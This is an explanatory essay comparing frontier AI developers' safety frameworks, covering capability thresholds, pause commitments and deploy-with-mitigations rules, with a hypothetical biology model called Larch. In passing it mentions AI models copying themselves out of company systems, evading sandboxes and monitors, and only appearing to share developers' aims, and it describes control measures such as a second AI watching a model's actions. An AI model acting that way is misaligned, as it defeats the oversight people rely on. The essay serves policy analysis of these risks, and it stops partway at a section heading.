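# Stopping AI development or deploying with mitigations when capability thresholds are crossed

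## What a capability threshold is and what can follow when a model crosses one

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, under various titles. These documents name the abilities the company would regard as dangerous in a model and state what it will do once a model has them. Most cover help with making biological weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research. A capability threshold is a described level of one of these abilities that triggers a response the developer announced beforehand. Some developers have promised to stop work at that point, others to add protections and continue. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

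### From a harm to a threshold

A developer can start with a harm and work back to the abilities a model would need to help cause it. Meta (2025) does this in version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*. One catastrophic outcome on its list is the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. The framework then describes a threat scenario, which is a path by which a model could help bring about that outcome. In this case, a small group without much training learns enough to carry out complex laboratory work. To help them, a model would need abilities such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. Meta tests an early version of the model for those abilities and continues training if it lacks them. If the model has them, Meta runs harder tests of whether it would let someone carry out the scenario.

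The harder tests may include uplift studies. Uplift is how much a model improves someone's ability to cause a given harm, compared with what they could do without it. In Meta's version, one group works with the model while a control group has only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, used search engines and textbooks as its baseline and excluded other companies' language models, on the ground that a rival's dangerous model does not make one's own acceptable. Against Meta's baseline, the same model could show less uplift because a rival had already released a model with similar capabilities.

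Suppose that partway through training a model called Larch, its developer finds that people with a basic course in biology get far closer to producing a known pathogen with Larch's help than similar people do with a search engine. The developer's framework has a threshold at about that level. OpenAI (2023) set such a threshold in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, where a model counts as "high" risk if it enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat.

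A developer has to detect a crossing in time, since a model can pass a threshold between one test and the next. In 2023, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power spent on training, adjusted for better methods). It aimed to design the tests to trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would cross the threshold. A model that only just passes one test as safe then has at most four times as much effective compute at the next. This is still within the sixfold margin, so training can continue for a while as the tests run.

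When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to make a different argument that it is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) borrows from nuclear power and aviation the idea of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. For a weak model, the developer can make a short argument, called an inability argument, that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, so it hardly matters who uses it or what they ask. In the paper's example, a developer must show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million, and does so by showing that the model stays under a list of capability red lines. According to the paper, the developer must also justify where those lines are placed. Proof that a model is below a threshold is worth little unless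 models below that threshold really are safe.

Above the threshold, the developer can no longer make this argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) compares the situation to guarding a diamond from a robber. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Larch's developer must now argue from control, which for a model that could help with weapons means showing that mitigations work. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, from training it to refuse certain requests to guarding the computers that store it. A developer who cannot show this should not proceed, though there are several ways to stop or to proceed only in part.

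### Four responses to one model

The most drastic response is to stop the training run, so that Larch gets no better at biology or anything else. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause training when a model triggered a test, unless the security measures for the next level were already in place. If the model had overshot the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and senior staff would meet to decide whether to delete them. Such a pause does not affect existing products, and Anthropic planned to keep supplying its partners with current models during one.

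The developer can instead finish training Larch and withhold it from release. Nobody outside the company then gets the model's help with pathogens, while staff can keep studying it and perhaps use it in their own research. However, the company still has a model that other people would like to steal. Meta's "high" level worked this way in 2025, with no external release and access limited to a core research team.

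The next option is to release the model only to a restricted group. A vaccine laboratory may need Larch's knowledge of pathogens, and no filter can separate the useful part from the dangerous part. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 with what it called tiered access, for vetted users under strict oversight, and gave cancer research as its example. Developers differ in how they classify this response. OpenAI listed restricting deployment to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, so a company following its rules could count a very narrow release as deployment with mitigations, while an outsider might say the company had withheld the model.

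Finally, the developer can release Larch to everyone with mitigations. The model refuses requests for help with weapons, separate classifiers screen its inputs and outputs, and staff watch for abuse. Before such a release, Anthropic required in 2023 that world-class experts try and fail to get dangerous help from the protected system, spending at least many dozens of hours on each topic. Anthropic doubted that a developer could ever pass this test after publishing the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights may be able to train the refusals away.

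### Risk before and after mitigation

The danger Larch poses straight out of training is very different from the danger it poses in the form customers use. OpenAI's 2023 framework therefore gave every model two scores, each "low", "medium", "high" or "critical". The first came from testing a version without mitigations, which might have had extra training for the misuse in question, and the second came from running the same tests on a version with mitigations. OpenAI would deploy a model only if the second score was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. If Larch had scored "high" without mitigations and "medium" with them, OpenAI could have deployed it under these rules. If it had scored "critical" without mitigations and "high" with them, OpenAI could have kept developing it but not released it to the public. The second score was meant to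 measure what is usually called residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations are applied.

The score without mitigations still matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers. OpenAI therefore tied its security effort to that score. Anthropic used similar reasoning to decide where to put the threshold itself. Further training costing less than one per cent of the original run could almost certainly remove a model's refusals, so Anthropic measured what a model knows, including what it would refuse to share.

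Theft is one of several risks that exist before a model is released, so a promise that covers only release does not address them. Anthropic called these containment risks, which come from merely possessing a powerful model, as distinct from deployment risks, which come from its use. Malicious staff can misuse an unreleased model. A model might also act on its own, and OpenAI's "critical" level for autonomy included a model able to copy itself out of the company's systems. METR adds that developers can detect and correct some faults only during training, such as when a model merely appears to share its developers' aims.

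### How far stop rules and mitigation rules differ

Stopping and mitigating overlap in developers' frameworks. A stop rule responds to a threshold by halting work or withholding the model, but most of the stop clauses that METR quotes include a condition for resuming work. Microsoft will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until its mitigation practices catch up with the risk. Meta's 2025 rule to "stop development" likewise applied only until the company found adequate mitigations. NVIDIA promises mechanisms to pause development "when necessary" but does not give the condition for restarting. A mitigation rule lets work proceed once mitigations are sufficient. Under Amazon's, the company applies safeguards to a model that crosses a threshold and will not deploy it until they are good enough.

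A rule can require a developer to stop work when a model crosses a capability threshold unless mitigations are sufficient, or it can allow work to proceed past the threshold only if mitigations are sufficient. The two rules are logically equivalent, because each forbids work only when the model has crossed the threshold and the mitigations are insufficient. Two developers following this rule can still behave very differently, depending on which activities count as work, what they do while nobody knows whether the mitigations are sufficient, and who decides what "sufficient" means, and when.

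P may cover release alone or training as well. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. It lists Amazon, xAI and the Korean company Naver only for deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA only for development. Under Amazon's rule, Larch's developer could keep training it indefinitely without releasing it, while Anthropic's 2023 rule would require the developer to have the security measures in place before training continued.

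Missing evidence is probably the most common case in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence is this unclear, what happens next depends on the default. Safety cases, as Buhl and colleagues describe them, start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Magic, a small developer of coding models, wrote a similar default into its policy. If its models pass a set score on a coding benchmark before it has built proper tests for dangerous abilities, it halts development until the tests are ready. Amazon's clause takes effect when evaluations show that a model has met a threshold and that the safeguards fall short, so, read literally, it requires nothing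 while the results are unclear.

Most frameworks are vaguest about what counts as "sufficient". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer should set in advance a measurable standard of protection for each measurable sign of danger, and should pause if it cannot meet that standard. The paper scores the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and finds that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as large as a pause, and tend to promise to develop mitigations later without specifying them now. Google DeepMind, for instance, asks whether mitigations have brought the risk to an "appropriate" level. xAI sets numerical limits, and will deploy a system if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. But a limit fixed in advance can still be lenient.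 xAI's limit for dishonest answers on a test called MASK is one in two. Buhl and colleagues also warn against fixing too much too early, since highly specific promises may not suit future models that are still poorly understood. Anthropic had the same worry in 2023. It specified the measures for its third level of risk, the next one up at the time, but for the fourth it promised only to define the level before it first trained a third-level model.

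### The first frameworks, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, was the first of these documents. Anthropic loosely based its levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and drew on ideas from the researcher Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals (now METR). It committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. OpenAI followed on 18 December with the two-score system, and said that pausing might be necessary as a last resort.

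Governments then turned what two companies had done into a general expectation. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The commitments are voluntary, and their central clause contains both kinds of rule. The signatories set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and continue developing or deploying a model only if they judge that the residual risk stays below those thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from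 governments "as appropriate", and judge whether a model has crossed them.

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, shortly before the French summit. Its labels were among the plainest, with "stop development" for the critical level, "do not release" for the high level and "release" for the moderate level. Besides mitigation, the framework gave Meta another way to lower a model's risk level. If a model seemed able to carry out a threat scenario, Meta would pause and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add new scenarios to the framework and reassess the model, which could then drop to a lower level without being changed. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a comparable provision for tests that turned out to be too cautious. Both companies have since rewritten their stop rules. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that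 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* no longer includes the words "stop development" in its sentence on the critical threshold.

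## The case for promising in advance to stop

Between 2023 and 2025, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a stop rule that covered development as well as release, before it believed it had a model dangerous enough to trigger the rule. Defenders of stop rules see this timing as the main reason to have them, because they think a company should decide what to do about a dangerous model before it has one. How much a company has decided in advance depends on the rule's wording, and the three rules differ considerably in what triggers a stop and what ends it.

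### Meta's four steps

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without that model, and if Meta could not mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. A model that gave significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario was "high", and Meta would keep it in-house until mitigations brought the risk down to "moderate". Meta planned to weigh benefits against risks for models below the critical level, which implies that the prospect of medical advances, for example, would not justify continuing past it.

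Suppose that Larch, the imaginary biology model, seems able to guide a small, untrained group through the laboratory work in one of Meta's scenarios. Meta would pause development while it investigated, and would let only a small number of experts use the model. It would first add mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate "to the extent possible", then run a threat modelling exercise to check whether any other barrier would still prevent the catastrophe. If it found one, such as the group having no way to buy a restricted material, Meta would add that barrier to the framework as a new threat scenario, rerun the tests, and assign Larch to whatever level now fitted. If it found none, Meta would keep looking for mitigations and would not develop the model further until it had adequate ones.

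The third step looks like a loophole, because Larch can leave the critical level without anyone changing Larch. Meta reasoned that each scenario describes an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so the catastrophe cannot happen while any essential part is blocked. That holds only as long as the remaining barrier does, and the barrier may be outside Meta's control. A supplier could relax its checks next year, and Larch's weights would still exist. However, Meta wrote that a model reassessed in this way could move to the high level, where the rule was "do not release". In that case training could resume, but release would still have to wait for mitigations.

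### OpenAI's limits on development

Under the two-score system that OpenAI adopted in 2023, it could continue developing a model only if the model scored "high" or lower after mitigations. This limit applied to forecasts as well as test results. If OpenAI expected a model to reach "critical" before mitigations, it had to have the mitigations ready by the time the model reached that level, so the stop was meant to come before the dangerous model existed. OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that such a model would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

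The 2023 limit exempted "safety-enhancing development", and OpenAI said it would turn its efforts towards solving the safety problem. This makes a halt easier to accept, since researchers would still have work to do. But someone has to separate safety work from capability work, which can be hard. For instance, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

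OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the scores with two capability thresholds. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" capability opens a new route. In biology, this could be helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. In cybersecurity, it could be finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human involvement. For AI research, one of the tests is whether a model lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In all three areas, reaching the Critical threshold requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet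 a Critical standard".

The word "specified" means that the instruction, read on its own, lets development resume once OpenAI has written down what adequate safeguards would be, even if it has not built them. Elsewhere in the document, however, OpenAI requires critical systems to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Together, the clauses require OpenAI to write a standard and then meet it. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level, so the halt was partly a placeholder. OpenAI had no plan yet for development beyond that point and promised not to continue without one.

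### Anthropic's pause, 2023 to 2025

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. Under the policy's 2023 version, Anthropic would first analyse whether the test that triggered a pause had been too cautious. If so, staff would write new tests and the board would approve a revised policy before training resumed. If the model was in fact close to the next level of risk, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

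The second version, of October 2024, replaced Anthropic's fixed tests with a requirement that staff make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept this requirement. If staff could not make that case, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold and upgrade to stronger mitigations, which would allow work to continue. Stopping would become an option only if those mitigations were not ready.

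Even then, Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from customers and replace it with a weaker one, or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was met. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to take these steps.

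The policy therefore came to require a response on weaker evidence, but the required response became milder. In 2023 a triggered test stopped training unless the next level's security was already in place. By 2025 doubt alone was enough to trigger a response, but Anthropic could try several other measures before it had to withdraw or delete a model. Anthropic kept the pause in this form until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

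### Why decide before the model exists

The general form of these rules comes partly from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes a developer promising to have certain mitigations in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment or development if those mitigations are missing. In his example, the model's advice is good enough to give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than one in ten, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer that cannot yet protect such a model should not deploy it "or even store" it. Since a developer cannot avoid storing a model it has just trained, Karnofsky concludes that it would probably have to pause when it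 sees the capability coming.

The most basic argument for stopping development is that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. It could be stolen, and OpenAI's framework describes other dangers that don't involve outsiders. If AI systems take over AI research, new capabilities and risks may appear faster than staff can find and deal with them. A model that can carry out cyberattacks for long periods without direction might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to track every other risk. A promise not to release these models would not address either problem. A developer could instead promise to contain such a model during training, but it would need to know how, and in 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for the critical level.

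The argument is weaker when the concern is that a model could help people build known weapons. Before release, the main danger from such a model is that someone steals the weights or an insider misuses them, and good security addresses much of that. Anthropic accepted this in 2025, when it treated meeting the security standard as enough for training to continue, even if the protections needed for release were not ready. So the danger of development supports a halt mainly for models that might cause harm on their own or speed up AI research, and for developers whose security is poor.

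A default of stopping also changes what happens when test results are unclear. Under a rule like Amazon's, work can continue, while Anthropic's 2025 rule counted unclear results against the developer. Anthropic expected a "substantial period" in which it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either. OpenAI's safety group judged all the available evidence, and could conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold because its automated test scores were below the levels OpenAI had set in advance.

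How much this default demands depends on the standard of proof. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). One reader replied that even if a model passed every test anyone had thought of, its developer should pause until it had strong evidence that there were no catastrophic problems nobody had thought of. Hubinger agreed that such evidence was needed, and said this was why he favoured tests of whether developers understand how their models work. But nobody could pass such a test in 2023. Anthropic itself wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". A rule that requires proof nobody can provide is a ban, and a company that does not want a ban will choose an easier standard.

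One argument for promising early is that developers are prone to motivated reasoning once they have trained a model. By then a developer has spent the money and has customers waiting, so it has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous test result in whatever way lets it proceed. Making the promise two years earlier is much easier, because the company is giving up something it does not yet have, and it may not even expect the promise to take effect. Karnofsky points out in his Carnegie Endowment paper that people who think dangerous capabilities are near and people who think they will never arrive can sign the same promise, since the sceptics expect it to require little of them beyond the testing.

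The companies expected this pressure. OpenAI planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test its responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and in 2025 to prepare "internal stakeholders" for one. A company that has budgeted on the assumption that it will never stop probably won't stop just because it promised to in a policy document.

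*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the conditions for a pause that a careful person might have set in 2020, such as an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and the essay concludes that companies should pause now, as they would have promised to if they had set those conditions in advance. This is weak evidence of what anyone would really have written, because it is easy to pick conditions in hindsight, knowing which ones models have met. But a capability that sounded alarming in advance can indeed seem ordinary once a product has it.

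Sometimes people also learn that a capability was less dangerous than they feared. In 2023 Anthropic said it would impose stricter measures on a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. In October 2024 it turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that required only more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, needed the stricter measures. Anthropic may well have been right, but a company under commercial pressure would give the same explanation, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell learning from rationalising. Deciding early therefore helps only if the developer cannot easily change its mind later.

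Supporters of stop rules also expect them to bring safety work forward, because a developer that may have to halt its research has a strong reason to finish its mitigations first. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, Anthropic argued when it announced its policy that the prospect of a pause "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", because solving them allows the company to build larger models. Karnofsky adds that developers who forecast when a capability will arrive know when the protections must be ready and can hire for them. He quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, misuse and interpretability teams had "to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the third level of risk.

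That is the company's own account, and it does not show that the threat of a halt was the cause, since a firm that had promised only to delay release would also have needed those teams. The incentive should still be stronger under a halt, because a delayed release costs the company some months of revenue from one model, while a halt in training also delays every model that would have built on it. This depends on staff believing that the halt would happen. If they expect management to rewrite the rule when the time comes, they have less reason to hurry.

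Finally, outsiders can check a stop more easily than a mitigation. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but judging whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, in OpenAI's phrase, requires access to the model and to records of how people use it. A pause in training is harder to check than a pause in releases, because training happens on private computers and could continue for months without the public knowing. Employees would know, however. Anthropic promised them an anonymous way to report violations, and OpenAI let them ask for a summary of the test results and of the safety group's recommendation. Outsiders can at least see when a company changes the rule. Anthropic committed to publishing each version before it took effect, along with a log of the differences, so it had to drop the pause publicly in 2026.

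### What the qualifiers leave

The main objection is that the rules have so many conditions that they may never require anyone to stop. Meta's rule is the easiest to criticize, because it treated a model as critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta itself proposed that context. Suppose Larch would be too dangerous as a public download. Meta could instead propose to offer it through its own servers, with filters that block nearly all questions about biology. Meta could then mitigate the risk, so Larch would not be critical and the duty to stop would never arise. Almost any model is safe if its deployment is narrow enough, so a developer that wanted to avoid the critical level usually could.

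Critics also point to the phrase "commercially practicable", which weakens the stop rule less than it seems to because it qualifies a different duty. Meta promised to protect a critical model from hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", but it did not apply the commercial condition to stopping development. The phrase still matters because a halted model remains on the company's computers and would be just as useful to a thief as a finished one. Meta could therefore have fully obeyed its rule by stopping all work on Larch, and still have left the weights less well protected than the danger called for because better protection cost too much.

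Other developers' commitments were flexible in other ways. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, as Karnofsky quotes it in his Carnegie Endowment paper, says that if mitigations are not ready the company will "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The company could therefore add protocols instead of pausing. Anthropic kept its pause rule, but in version 2.2 it made the security standard for avoiding a pause easier to meet. The new version excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders from the attackers Anthropic had to withstand, while the previous one excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

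These conditions are also easy to miss. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* said that "critical" meant development of the model "must stop", but left out the part about mitigation. A company can therefore get credit for a firm promise when it has made a conditional one.

Defenders reply that nearly every sensible stop has conditions. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must "have some resumption condition in mind", and should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. The policy writers did not want an open-ended stop. One reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in October 2023 that simply ceasing to build the technology "doesn't make much sense to me". A conditional stop still changes what happens before the condition is met. Suppose Larch crosses a threshold in March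 and its developer needs until September to build adequate protections. If the rule covers only release, Larch may become more capable during those six months, and the protections may no longer be adequate when they are ready. A rule that covers development would keep Larch as it was in March. The developer also cannot leave the question unresolved if it wants to resume work, because someone with authority must first declare that the condition is met.

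This reply is good when the exit condition is demanding and hard to fake. It suits Anthropic's security requirement best, because Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security or related jobs to meet the standard. It suits Meta's rule less well. Meta promised to pause as soon as a model appeared to enable a scenario, which is a real change of default, but it could end the pause by judging that some barrier remained. For OpenAI's critical rows, the strength of the reply depends on how one reads "specified". If writing a standard is enough to restart work, the halt could be very short.

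One of Hubinger's readers suggested setting a numerical condition for ending a pause. In his made-up example, a company stops if a model scores above 20 on one test of deception and resumes only when it scores below 10 on a second, more cautious test. Another reader answered that this would be nice but that writing such a policy was "a hard open problem", because nobody had tests that good. A stricter condition is easy to state in words. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing, describes an ideal pause that would end when it was clear how to go somewhat further "with negligible catastrophic risk", and would start again before the next step that was not clearly safe. According to the essay, the right course could plausibly be decades of pauses and small advances. No company's rule is nearly this strict. Companies' rules let them resume once they have mitigations they themselves judge adequate,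 which a developer can hope to have within months.

Some defenders have since become less hopeful about what a single company will do. Karnofsky had already warned in his Carnegie Endowment paper against expecting voluntary promises "to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities". In a later interview, which a reader quotes under *RSPs are pauses done right*, he said that these policies were never mainly a promise to pause "no matter what everyone else is doing". Another reader, looking back, found Hubinger's essay mostly reasonable but thought it should have said that companies were unlikely to pause alone until they reached a reasonable level of safety. Anthropic's first policy is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's account of the intention, since it ruled out rivals' models as an excuse, although it allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency.

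## The case for continuing under tested mitigations

If a company is unlikely to stop alone for long, it matters a lot how the company handles a dangerous model while work continues. OpenAI has a mitigation rule for models that reach its High threshold and has published the steps in some detail.

### OpenAI's procedure for a High model

Suppose OpenAI had trained Larch. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with the tools available in 2021, so Larch would still count as High even if other companies were already selling equally helpful models.

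Before release, staff run automated tests on a version of Larch that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether Larch is High or ask for slower and deeper evidence, such as laboratory studies.

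If Larch is High, staff list the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm in the planned deployment. A novice might ask for a laboratory protocol directly, disguise the request, or spread it over several accounts. For each path, staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a score it has to reach. OpenAI might test the refusals by asking experts to break them and recording how much effort each success takes. It might test the monitoring by measuring what share of harmful requests the monitors catch and how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices. OpenAI could also close off a path by changing who gets Larch, such as by offering it only to vetted laboratories.

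This replaced the 2023 system, in which OpenAI ran the same capability tests again on the protected model. OpenAI now calls that approach "flawed" without explaining why. One weakness is that a model can get a low score by refusing every test question, even if a well-known trick would make it answer them all.

The requirements for a High model differ by subject. In biology, OpenAI requires security controls on the weights, and safeguards against misuse before external release. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully before large-scale use inside the company. These might include a second AI system that watches the model's actions, or limits on the model's internet access. For AI research, the table of thresholds lists only security controls.

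Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which sets out each path to harm, the evidence for the safeguards against it, the residual risk and any known gaps in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a narrower release. It tries to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, and can accept the residual risk and decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

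### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

At the end of this procedure, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's staff can meet this standard by showing that they have dealt with all "plausible known" paths to that harm. The standard is demanding in that excellent refusals don't make up for an unblocked path, but it doesn't cover paths that nobody has thought of. OpenAI also doesn't say how small the remaining risk has to be, whereas the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched had a numerical target. OpenAI does require each safeguard to reach a score, but staff choose the scores for each deployment, and OpenAI describes its published examples of safeguards and tests as illustrative.

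OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risk in practice. The procedural requirements are stronger, since staff must now write down every path to harm and measure every safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, questions how much assurance OpenAI demands and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the standard of proof, but a company that followed the procedure honestly would still learn a good deal about its weak points.

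Leaving the number out is defensible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, points out that nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from records of how often components have failed. AI developers have no comparable records, so any figure they gave would be mostly expert guesswork. They could still publish measurable requirements, such as how many hours a model's refusals must withstand experts trying to bypass them, but OpenAI's framework does not specify those either.

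OpenAI may have kept this framework longer than it intended. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to combine safeguards for training with those for release.

### Meta changes "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

On 7 April 2026, Meta moved closer to a rule of this kind for its most dangerous category of models. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document and changed the label for critical models from "stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". The label for high models changed from "do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

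The rule itself changed less than the labels. Meta may continue developing a critical model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", which means it must have completed its risk assessments and defined, implemented and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Until then development has to stop, much as it did under the 2025 rule. Meta says work could not carry on as usual anyway, because protecting such a model means giving very few people access to the weights, which is "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

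So a conditional stop remains, but stopping is no longer the default. In 2025 the normal response to a critical model was to stop unless mitigations were adequate, whereas in 2026 it is to continue with mitigations and stop if they fail. The two conditions are nearly the same, but the change could matter inside a company. A team that expects to continue will plan its budget and its next model around continuing, and a manager who wants to halt the work will seem to be asking for an exception.

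The new rule is tighter in one respect. Under the 2025 definition, Meta could keep a model out of the critical category by proposing a deployment narrow enough to be safe. It still can for dangers that arise from release, but a model is now also critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, whatever Meta plans to do with it afterwards. Meta also added loss of control, which includes a model disabling or evading the systems that monitor it, to its list of catastrophic risks.

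Meta promised to record a justification for each update to the framework in a change log. In the April 2026 entry, it lists the new labels and says that every level now permits work to proceed with sufficient mitigations, but it doesn't explain why it dropped "stop". It comes closest to an explanation in a section on benefits, where it says it wants to reduce serious risks "without also eliminating the benefits" it hoped to deliver.

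Meta is more willing than OpenAI to publish pass marks. For BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions, Meta gives the example of requiring a model above the moderate level to respond safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under a typical set of attacks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to three in five questions under attack. Attackers can usually try again, so refusals at that rate would do more to delay a determined person than to stop one, and the developer would also need monitoring or access limits. Meta says it may raise the mark for more dangerous models or deployments, and it also requires wider evidence before release. Outsiders can still challenge a 40 per cent mark more easily than OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize".

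### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days after Meta's, separates training from release more sharply. If a model could help people carry out attacks, the company requires mitigations against misuse before external release, but not before internal use or further training. Training does depend on protecting the weights, but the company can do this by matching the security that others apply to similar models. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires mitigations before high-risk internal use.

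According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frameworks have developers ask first whether a model has a dangerous capability, then whether the safeguards make it acceptable to train or deploy the model anyway. For the second question, Microsoft asks whether its measures "effectively reduce potential harms", and Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks", for example by preventing malicious users from reliably accessing the capability. The table gives Google DeepMind's 2026 rule and the other three companies' rules as they stood when METR surveyed them in 2025.

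| Developer | Top threshold | Response | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm | Secure the weights; add misuse mitigations before external release | Residual risk at an "acceptable level", supported by a safety case |
| Microsoft | A dangerous capability whose risk Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Pause development and deployment | Mitigation practices catch up with the risk |
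| Amazon | A "critical capability threshold" | Apply safeguards; withhold the model until they are good enough | Safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks" |
| xAI | Set limits on unsafe and dishonest answers | Deploy only if the model is within the limits | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; dishonest answers on MASK in fewer than 1 in 2 cases |

Of these four companies, only Microsoft promises to pause development if its mitigations in general are inadequate. Google DeepMind could have to delay training if its security is poor. Amazon's and xAI's rules restrict only deployment.

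### Why a developer might prefer mitigations

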